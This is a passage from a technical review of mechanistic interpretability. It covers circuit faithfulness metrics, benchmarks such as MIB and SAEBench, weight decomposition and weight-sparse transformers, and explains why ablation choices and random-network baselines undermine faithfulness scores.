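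Let $F(C)$ be the average lead of the right name when only the heads in circuit $C$ work normally, and $F(M)$ the lead in the full model. Wang and colleagues set three criteria:

- **Faithfulness** requires $|F(M)-F(C)|$ to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the lead. This is behavioural faithfulness.
- **Completeness** requires $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ to be small for every set of heads $K$ in the circuit. In other words, removing the same heads should affect the circuit and the model alike.
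- **Minimality** requires that, for each head $v$, there is some set $K$ whose removal makes $v$ matter, so that $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$ is large.

The backup heads show why completeness matters. When the team disabled all the name movers, the lead fell by only 5%. A circuit without the backup heads could match the model on ordinary runs, but with the name movers disabled it would fail while the model would keep working.

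Even if $K$ can include only whole heads, a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets $K$, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, then whole groups of similar heads, and found only small gaps. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the gaps were as large as 3.09, or 87% of the full model's lead. The circuit therefore failed the hardest completeness test. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the lead by only about 1%.

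They also tested a simpler circuit with about half as many heads, leaving out the backup heads and those that push against the right answer. Its gap from the full model on ordinary runs was only 0.1, so it was better by behavioural faithfulness alone. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, although the search for damaging sets found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

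The count of 26 heads also leaves out much of what the model needs. Wang and colleagues kept all the layers of ordinary neurons in place without explaining them. Disabling all of those layers after the first left the model unable to do the task.

The simple account correctly predicted a weakness in the model. If both names appear twice, discarding repeated names no longer picks out the right one. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence saying that Mary had a good day, the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John lowered the rate to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the heads behave on them.

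### Scoring circuits at many sizes

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a benchmark that compares methods for finding circuits instead of individual circuits. Each method ranks a model's connections by importance. The benchmark then builds circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and calculates

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

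where $m$ is the lead of the right answer over the answer to an altered prompt, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same lead as the model.

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different goals, so they report two summaries of the curve. One is the area under it, which is larger for circuits that do the task well, even if they outperform the model. The other is the area between the curve and 1,

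$$\mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the connections. This distance is zero only if circuits of every size match the model, and it counts doing too well as an error. It is therefore the better measure of behavioural faithfulness.

The table gives the distance for several methods, where lower is better. The best method estimates how much the right answer's lead would change if each connection carried its value from an altered prompt. A variant ranks whole components instead of connections. Another method looks for components with similar activity and doesn't test causes.

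| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic, Llama | Easy science questions, Llama | Hard science questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Estimated effect of connections | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Estimated effect of components | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Similar activity | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

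A random ranking scores about 0.75 because its circuits reproduce almost none of the measured behaviour until they contain more than half of the connections. The distances for names and arithmetic are near zero, which means that small circuits can reproduce nearly all of the behaviour on those tasks. The same method does worse on science questions, but the score doesn't show whether the model uses more of its connections for them or the method is worse at finding the right ones.

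The score is also insensitive to differences between small circuits, because sizes below 10% of the connections make up a tenth of the range and so have only a tenth of the weight. Suppose one method's circuits recover nothing up to 1% of the connections and everything from 2% upwards, while another's recover nothing up to 5% and everything from 10% upwards. The second method needs circuits five times as large, but its distance is only 0.06 higher.

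The poor results for whole components are partly due to how the benchmark measures size. Including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections, so these circuits can't be as small. The results also depend on the choice of ablation. For the names task in GPT-2 Small, estimating effects with average activity gave a distance of 0.29, compared with 0.03 for altered prompts. The benchmark tests circuits with altered prompts, which gives methods that use them an advantage.

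*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that entrants in a later competition on this benchmark did particularly well by combining several rankings or filtering out components with unstable effects. Accurate curves don't guarantee that a circuit contains the right connections. In a network that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, the best method on average scored 0.71 at separating the circuit's connections from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

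### Active features and lost performance

Researchers draw a similar curve for sparse autoencoders. They plot the average number of active features, usually written $L_0$, against either the error in reconstructing the activations or the harm to the language model when it has to use the reconstruction. A common measure of the harm is the share of loss recovered,

$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0},$$

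where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's usual error in predicting the next word fragment, $H^*$ its error with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ its error with the activations set to zero. If these are 3, 3.4 and 11, the autoencoder recovers 95% of the loss. That sounds nearly perfect, but an increase of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the right word fragment falls by about a third. The percentage looks high because replacing a layer's activations with zeros does so much damage.

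A good position on the curve doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either. An autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could store every activation as its own feature. It could then reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active feature, but it would be no more informative than a lookup table. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give this example in *SAEBench* and then test how well the curve predicts performance in practice. They trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures, including reconstruction.

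One measure detects feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to respond to some of the cases it should cover. For example, an autoencoder may have one feature for words starting with S and another for the word "snake". Both should be active for "snake", but the autoencoder can activate only the "snake" feature if that feature also carries the information about the first letter. The general feature then responds to most words starting with S but not to "snake", so its obvious label is wrong. Here, the pressure to activate fewer features makes the explanation less faithful.

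Another measure tests whether researchers can change one fact in a model without changing related ones. For example, they might change the model's features for Paris so that its output places the city in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the curve did not reliably predict the other results. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general and specific features at several levels, reconstructed activations slightly less well than the leading designs. Yet they did best on five of the eight measures, especially with 40 to 200 active features. The oldest design was the worst at reconstruction, but with more than 200 active features it was the best at identifying a concept from a single feature. These results are for Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of about 65,000 features.

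No single number of active features was best for everything. Using fewer often made each feature easier to interpret, while using more improved reconstruction, reduced absorption and made it easier to change one fact at a time. Scores on some of the tests for cleanly separated concepts were best with more than 400 active features. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and made individual features easier to label, but for most designs they worsened absorption and made it harder to remove an unwanted concept.

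Some of these conclusions may not apply to other models. For example, the Matryoshka design's advantage at removing unwanted concepts did not appear in the smaller model Pythia-160M. Several measures also cover only the few concepts for which researchers have labelled data.

In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues test mechanistic faithfulness more directly. They looked for the part of Gemma-2-2B that holds the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, then swapped its activity between prompts. On easy science questions, the swaps had the predicted effect 54% of the time using sparse autoencoder features and 63% using the layer's original neurons, averaged over layers. Swaps using directions trained specifically to capture the answer's position reached 76%.

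### Counting features and counting bits

As described earlier, *Interpretability as Compression* judges a sparse autoencoder by the length of the message needed to send a layer's activations. If the dictionary has $D$ features and the strength of each active feature takes $B$ bits, the message takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

bits for each word fragment.

The table applies this to GPT-2 Small, with 7 bits for each strength. The last row is the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible text of 128 word fragments.

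| How to send the activations | Numbers sent | Bits for each word fragment |
|---|---|---|
| All original values | 768 | 5,376 |
| Sparse autoencoder with 25,000 features | 65 | 1,405 |
| One feature for every possible text | 1 | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because it multiplies the 7 bits by the number of bits needed to identify the feature instead of adding the two. After this correction, the autoencoder still has the shortest message, but the extreme dictionary's message is now shorter than sending every value. The comparison is also somewhat unfair because the autoencoder accounts for only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the other two methods lose no information.

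The message lengths leave out the dictionary, which the recipient also needs. As in the two-part code, the dictionary's length matters less as the number of messages grows. At 8 bits per number, a dictionary of 25,000 features would take about 154 million bits. The shorter messages would save that many bits after about 39,000 word fragments. The extreme dictionary could never save as many bits as it takes up, because it would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

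Counting bits instead of active features also changes when an autoencoder should split features. Suppose it has features for two properties, each present in 10% of inputs. It could replace these with three features, for inputs with only the first property, only the second, or both. Splitting always reduces the average number of active features, since an input with both properties activates one feature instead of two. But it shortens the message only if the properties occur together often enough.

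| How often both properties occur | Active features: two features / three | Bits: two features / three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (unrelated properties) | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.94 / 0.95 |
| 8% of inputs (closely related) | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.69 |

Minimising description length therefore adds a new feature for a common combination but not for every coincidence. It can also favour hierarchies, because a message needs to specify whether an animal is a bird only if there is an animal. A method that minimises the number of active features would instead learn "bird" and "animal other than a bird", since keeping a general "animal" feature active for birds raises that number. The second is an absorbed feature like the one for S. The better results of the Matryoshka design are consistent with an advantage for hierarchies, although its training doesn't minimise description length.

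The paper tests the approach on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The researchers trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and numbers of active features, then compared those with the same reconstruction error. Autoencoders with few active features had large dictionaries whose entries resembled whole digits, while those with many active features used small fragments or points. The shortest description came from an autoencoder between these extremes, whose features looked like pen strokes and could appear in several digits.

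In this comparison, the shortest of several equally accurate descriptions was also the most meaningful to the researchers. But they judged the features by eye, which tests plausibility. The autoencoders also described pictures rather than a network's activity, so the experiment can't show whether shorter descriptions are more faithful to a network's mechanism. The paper also requires independent additivity, meaning that people can understand each feature separately and combine the results. Without this requirement, the shortest description could be impossible to read.

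### Dividing up the weights

Sparse autoencoders describe the numbers that pass through a network but not how its weights transform them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead divide the weights into simple pieces and look for the few that matter for each input. They apply this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights.

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, $\vec U\vec V^{\top}$. It measures how strongly the incoming activity points in the direction $\vec V$ and writes a proportional amount in the direction $\vec U$. The pieces, plus a small remainder, must add up to the model's weights. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each position in the text, from 0 for a piece that researchers can remove to 1 for one they must keep. Training favours low values.

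Bushnaq and colleagues require the model's output to stay the same whichever combination of supposedly unimportant pieces they remove, fully or partly. Removing all of them at once would be too weak a test because the effects of pieces the model uses can cancel out. If one piece adds 5 points to an answer and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the answer. There are too many combinations to check, so they try random ones and also search for the most harmful. The search resembles the worst-case allowance in compact proofs, but it provides no guarantee because it can miss a harmful combination.

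The same requirement discourages feature splitting. If two pieces did the same job in different contexts, keeping the unneeded one would double the effect.

The method found about 10,000 pieces in use across the model. On average, 205 of them (2.1%) mattered at each position. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different selections of pieces and without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it first predicted text that well.

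| What remains | Prediction error | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random partial removal of unimportant pieces | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The short description has an error of 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the full model. The model had already reached 2.94 after about an eighth of its training, so the description is missing much of what the model learned later. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features for a single layer of GPT-4, which retained about 10% on this scale. They caution that the scale may not be comparable across models.

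Searching for harmful removals gave worse results. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to the longer search, but they also argue that complete robustness would not be desirable. Their results support the claim that the selected pieces produce most of the model's behavior in typical cases, but not the claim that everything else is irrelevant.

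They compared their pieces with transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but imitate a layer's computation instead of its activity. A transcoder feature and a piece of a weight matrix are different sizes, so they counted parts in three ways. Their method had the better tradeoff between size and faithfulness each time. But they had trained it to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer separately. With matched training objectives, the clear advantage disappeared, although their method did better when the test differed from the training objective.

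A rank-one piece takes few numbers to write down, but it can still be part of more than one computation. Some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the incoming activity pointed along $\vec V$ or in the opposite direction. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a theoretical network in which eight rank-one pieces can represent 64 separate circuits without error, but each piece mixes eight of the circuits.

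To discourage such mixing, they penalise pieces that matter on many inputs, though they say they aren't confident this is the best way to make the pieces simple. In a discussion heading, they write that interpretability demands minimum description length, "but of what kind of description?" A short description of the weights is at best a proxy for a simple computation.

### Training networks to be simpler

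In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself simple. They trained language models on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

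"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" (Gao et al., 2025) compares a sparse model, in which most weights are zero, with an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The models were tested on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string of text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that reached a chosen level of performance while everything outside it was held at its average activity. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections on average, and the ratio was similar at every performance level tested. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model in place severely harmed performance on its task.

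The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer marks the position of the opening quotation mark and records its type. A later attention head finds that position and copies the type to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine of them, so the explanation covers only what the components do in this task. Some of these components responded to other things elsewhere in the training data.

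Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates the depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. Two opening brackets among 10 word fragments give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did make this mistake on long lists, and its errors followed the strength of the averaged signal.

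Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake as the sparse model. This suggests they may use a similar method, though different mechanisms can fail on the same inputs. The link to the averaged signal is more specific evidence about the sparse model.

Gao and colleagues found that, with the total number of weights held constant, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Increasing model size improved this tradeoff, especially when the number of nonzero weights stayed the same. The researchers estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and they had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

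*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) has since used the approach on models with about 416 million weights, but set at most 90% of them to zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can individually interpret the roles of a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

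Gao and colleagues acknowledge that testing faithfulness by replacing activity with averages can miss problems that causal scrubbing would detect, and they consider some form of scrubbing necessary for full confidence. They also chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand because these looked simple.

To test whether their results apply to ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two at each layer. They then changed one part of the sparse model's activity and transferred the change to the ordinary model. In one test, they altered the signal for the type of quotation mark, and the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In another, they altered a signal for lines of code that should end in a colon, and the effect was weaker.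 These tests show that the two models share some information that researchers can manipulate, but not that the ordinary model uses the same small circuit as the sparse one. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

Removing weights from an ordinary network after training doesn't seem to have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this on image classifiers and found that the resulting circuits took up a larger share of the network's components. In one classifier, the circuits had 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer weights than before, but they used a larger share of the remaining weights.

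## How far faithfulness scores can be trusted

Researchers usually measure a circuit's faithfulness by disabling everything outside it. They have to decide what to disable and what to put in its place, and a circuit that scores well under one choice can score badly under another. Findings about whether small circuits are faithful therefore depend partly on these choices.

### The choices behind a circuit's score

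Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, gave an early demonstration of this. They list six choices that go into an ablation test:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to replace a component's whole output or only what it sends along particular connections
- what value to substitute
- whether to do this at every word or only at some
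- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to alter the circuit or everything else

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

The faithfulness scores of published circuits changed considerably with details of the test that had seemed unimportant. One of these circuits completes the sentence about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues described it as a set of connections, but they tested it by replacing the output of whole attention heads. That test leaves every connection between the remaining heads working, including any that the circuit doesn't contain.

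A circuit can also score differently when we damage a normal run than when we repair an altered one. In the first test, we run the model on a normal prompt and replace all activity outside the circuit with activity from an altered prompt, so information about the names can reach the output only through the circuit. In the second, we run the model on the altered prompt and paste in the circuit's normal activity. The information can then spread to parts outside the circuit, which may help produce the answer.

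The substituted value affects how large a circuit has to be. An average over similar sentences removes what differs between them, such as the names, but keeps what they share, such as the fact that a name should come next. Zeros remove both, so a circuit tested with zeros may need extra parts to establish that the next word is a name. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

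### Comparing circuits of equal size

Changes in scores would matter less if all tests ranked circuits in the same order. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng and colleagues examine whether they do, comparing only circuits with the same number of parts so that differences in size couldn't explain the results.

Their main faithfulness score for a circuit $S$ under ablation $a$ is

$$F_a(S)=-\mathbb{E}_{x\in V}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{S,a}(\cdot\mid x))\big],$$

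where $V$ is a set of 100 prompts, $p_M$ the full model's output distribution and $p_{S,a}$ the circuit's. A score closer to zero is better. They compare it with $Q(S)$, the share of answers on 100 other prompts for which the circuit agrees with the model. (For the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 Small has to name a later year, $Q$ is instead the share of acceptable years.) They always measure $Q$ with resampling, whichever ablation they use for $F$. The score misranks a pair of circuits, $B$ and $W$, if

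$$Q(B)>Q(W)\quad\text{but}\quad F_a(W)>F_a(B).$$

Suppose we run each of the 100 test prompts with replacement activity from three other prompts, which gives 300 answers. Circuit $B$ agrees with the model on 291 of them and circuit $W$ on 270, so $Q$ is 97% for $B$ and 90% for $W$. We then score both circuits with zero ablation. On every prompt in $V$, the model gives the right name a probability of 0.9, $B$ gives it 0.6 and $W$ gives it 0.8. The KL divergence is 0.33 bits for $B$ and 0.05 bits for $W$, so $F$ is −0.33 for $B$ and −0.05 for $W$. A researcher who trusted $F$ would choose $W$, even though its agreement with the model is 7 percentage points lower.

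The gaps between real circuits' scores are often smaller. In one pair of circuits for the names task, scored with mean ablation, one circuit agreed with the model on one more answer in 300 than the other did, but its KL divergence was about 0.3 bits higher.

Geng and colleagues started with published circuits for four language tasks and known circuits in ten small models built for benchmarking. They made edited versions by replacing anywhere from one part to three-quarters of the parts with others. Among the edited Greater-Than circuits, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation. A score unrelated to $Q$ would misrank about half. In the pairs that zero ablation misranked, the circuit that the score ranked higher had a $Q$ 25.5 points lower than the other's, on average. But zero ablation isn't always the least reliable. When they compared the published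 names circuit with its edited versions, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of pairs and zero ablation only 3.9%.

They then compared circuits that four automatic methods had found for the language tasks. EAP estimates the effect of each connection, and EAP-IG refines the estimate. ACDC removes connections one at a time, while Edge-SP learns which to keep. The table shows how often the score ranked the worse of two circuits found by the same method above the better one.

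| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Two other faithfulness scores, based on differences between the right and wrong answers, misranked similar shares of pairs under resampling.

The rates for resampling look worse than they are because resampling mostly misranked pairs with small gaps in $Q$. Of the 959 misranked pairs, half had a gap of no more than 0.67 points, and only 36, less than 1% of all the pairs compared, had a gap of 5 points or more. Under zero ablation, 506 of the 2,192 misranked pairs had a gap that large.

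Some misrankings also arise because $F$ measures probabilities and $Q$ measures answers. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.52 and "John" 0.48, a circuit that gives "Mary" 0.49 picks the wrong name but is far closer to the model's probabilities than one that gives "Mary" 0.9. Geng and colleagues would count the second circuit as better on this prompt, but someone who wants an explanation to reproduce the model's uncertainty could reasonably prefer the first.

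### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute many of the misrankings to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components receive signals from the rest of the model. Ablation replaces those signals, so the circuit runs under conditions that the model may never produce.

Suppose a neuron in the circuit activates when its inputs total more than 1, and a part of the model outside the circuit always supplies 0.6. If the circuit supplies 0.5, the neuron is active in the full model. It stays active under mean ablation, because the average of a constant signal is the same constant. Under zero ablation, it receives only 0.5 and is inactive. A different circuit that doesn't need the constant signal would score better under zero ablation, even if it described the model's normal computation less well.

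To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and had a gap in $Q$ of at least 0.5 points. They then restored some of the outside signals to their normal values, without changing either circuit, and checked whether the score now ranked the better circuit higher. In 96 of the 100 cases, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

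The test shows that the ranking depends on the outside signals, but it is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original mistake. Geng and colleagues made up to 50 attempts per pair. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of reversing the ranking for some unrelated reason, 50 attempts would produce at least one reversal about 95% of the time. Requiring the reversal to hold on new prompts rules out some flukes, but not a change that affects both sets of prompts alike. A useful control would be to restore signals at random for pairs that the score had ranked correctly and count how often those rankings reversed. The team says it ran no matched random controls.

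Their standard, $Q$, has a similar weakness because it comes from resampling, which also puts the circuit in an altered context. Resampling has an advantage in the table because it is both one of the tests and the standard for judging them. The high rates for zero ablation show that its results differ from those of resampling, but not that it is further from the model's mechanism.

A high $Q$ also doesn't guarantee the right mechanism. In one benchmark model, circuits with three-quarters of the known circuit's connections replaced still agreed with the model on 90% of answers, compared with 97% for the known circuit. In most of the benchmark models, the same change reduced agreement to about 11% or less. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown failures in ranking behaviour, not in identifying mechanisms.

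### Changing the whole procedure

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the procedure for finding circuits as well as the one for scoring them. It used the names task in GPT-2 Small and varied seven choices: the objective for ranking connections, the type of ablation, the altered prompts, the measure of faithfulness, the threshold for accepting a circuit, the wording of the prompts, and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen threshold.

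These circuits had between 10 and 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. The combination of ablation and altered prompts accounted for 79% of the variation in the logarithm of their size. So for this task, how simple the mechanism appears depends mostly on how researchers ablate the model.

The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the connections that appeared in either. Differences in size explain part of this, since a circuit with 10 connections can share at most 0.1% with one that has 10,000. About 18% of pairs combined those two sizes.

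Mahale also turned each circuit into a short statement like one a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, describing which part of the model contributed most and how many components were involved. Two circuits led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers, and the next most common to a few components, mainly in late layers. Even among circuits of the same size, the statements for 27% of pairs differed on the layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. Two analysts therefore could not count on reaching the same conclusion.

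Different circuits might still be interchangeable descriptions of one mechanism. If so, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Mahale measured this with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts, while chance alone would give about 59.7%. Kappa was therefore only 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement.

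The circuits were clearly not interchangeable, but this doesn't mean that the model has thousands of different mechanisms. The least accurate group of circuits was right only 51% of the time, about as often as random guessing between two names. Two circuits with random answers will match only by chance. A third of the circuits had just ten connections, so many of them probably didn't do the task.

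Comprehensiveness, which measures how much worse the model does without the circuit, helps explain how such circuits were accepted. Only 13 of 3,960 candidates failed this test, compared with between 63% and 78% for the other three measures. A circuit can pass it because a few of its connections are necessary for a behaviour, even if they aren't enough to produce it.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which varied the inputs instead of the analysis, found that circuits with different structures carried out the same computation. Mahale's results come from one model and one task, and a planned repetition on a second model had not yet been run.

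### Explanations of random networks

Researchers can also check a method by applying it to a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested a huge number of spots without correcting for chance matches.

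The paper repeats the exercise with a version of BERT whose weights are random. Some of the network's activity correlated with the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, and a simple classifier could predict that sentiment from the network's layers more accurately than chance. Random layers preserve some information about the words in a sentence, so a classifier can still learn to recognise traces of words such as "awful". Reading a concept from a network's activity therefore doesn't show that training taught the network to compute it.

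Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that they can find features that look interpretable even in random transformers. A feature in a random network may respond reliably to a particular word because the text contains regular patterns. A label for that feature could be accurate without revealing anything the network had learned.

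### When the mapping does the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interchange interventions need a further restriction to avoid this problem, even though they change a network's activity instead of only reading it. To swap a variable, researchers first need an invertible alignment map $\varphi$, which translates the network's activity into the variables of the explanation. They translate the activity from two inputs, replace the variable in one with its value from the other, and use $\varphi^{-1}$ to turn the result back into activity.

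The choice of map can change the score of a fixed network. The toy network from earlier, with $h_1=0.45p+0.05q$ and $h_2=0.05p+0.5q$, had an interchange accuracy of 81.25% under the explanation that each unit stores one input. Solving these two equations for $p$ and $q$ gives a linear map from the units to the inputs, which lets us swap $p$ alone instead of all of $h_1$. If the base input is (0, 1) and we take $p=1$ from the source input (1, 0), translating back to the units gives $h_1=0.5$ and $h_2=0.55$. Their sum, 1.05, is above the network's threshold of 1, so the network correctly outputs "true". With this map, the same network has an interchange accuracy of 100%.

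The perfect score is weak evidence for the explanation, because the activity after the swap is exactly what the network would have on the input (1, 1), so the test only checks whether the network gets that input right. Any network that answers all four inputs correctly and has different activity for each could pass with a suitable map, regardless of how it computes the answers.

Sutter and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain assumptions, including that different inputs produce different activity, a sufficiently flexible map can align any network perfectly with any algorithm. The map can identify the input from the network's activity, calculate the algorithm's variable itself, and produce new activity that leads to the desired output. Because the map can carry out the algorithm, a perfect alignment doesn't require the network to implement it.

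The same problem appeared in practice. When the maps were flexible, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on the names task. The smallest trained models tested also fitted the algorithm, even though they couldn't do the task.

Allowing only linear maps prevents this universal success, but it is hard to justify as a general rule because networks may store some information in a nonlinear form, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because they know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

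In one of their results, a simpler map was enough for a perfect score as training progressed, which suggests that the map's complexity is informative. The map is part of the explanation, so we should count it when we measure the explanation's length. A three-step algorithm that needs a million-weight map to connect it to the network isn't a short explanation. In this case, a high score counts as evidence only if the map's complexity is limited, though the theorem doesn't determine where to set the limit.

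### Baselines, repeated tests and stated uncertainty

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing each result with what the same method finds in a network of the same design with random weights. The paper reports that, for simple classifiers, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers could also randomise one part of the network, or use a copy from early in training, to find out where an effect comes from. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether sparse autoencoders do better than random baselines.

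With Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps, a perfect score for a trained model would be no better than the random model's score. The paper acknowledges that beating a random network is still a weak test. In the network with two copying components, for example, an explanation that named only one of them could beat the random network's score and still be wrong.

Researchers can also repeat a test with several ablations. If two circuits swap ranks when zeros replace resampled values, neither score alone is a good reason to prefer one. Agreement between scores doesn't prove that a circuit is better either, since all three of Geng and colleagues' measures rated the worse circuit as better in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between automatically found circuits for the language tasks. Geng and colleagues suggest that future explanations could state which outside signals a circuit depends on. This would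 make the explanations longer but clarify when they apply.

Mahale proposes listing every defensible combination of settings and reporting what percentage lead to the most common conclusion. In the study, 41% did, well below the 80% that even the most lenient standard required. A high percentage could still be misleading. Every circuit with at least 5,000 connections led to the same conclusion, and so did random circuits of that size. Analysts can therefore agree because their circuits are so large that the conclusion no longer depends on which connections they contain.

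Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how to state uncertainty in the simpler case of labelling single neurons in image models. They repeatedly resample the test images, label the neuron again each time, and report a set of labels that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. They also calculate how far measured scores can be from the true ones. With $n$ random images and $|C|$ possible labels, the measured accuracy of every label is within

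$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 1,000 labels and 10,000 images, that is 2.3 percentage points with 95% confidence.

A precise faithfulness score can still measure the wrong thing. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, a neuron is active on 5% of images and a concept appears in 0.1%. The neuron's activity matches the concept's presence on 95% of images, mostly because the neuron is usually inactive and the concept is usually absent. But when the neuron is active, the concept is present only 1.8% of the time.
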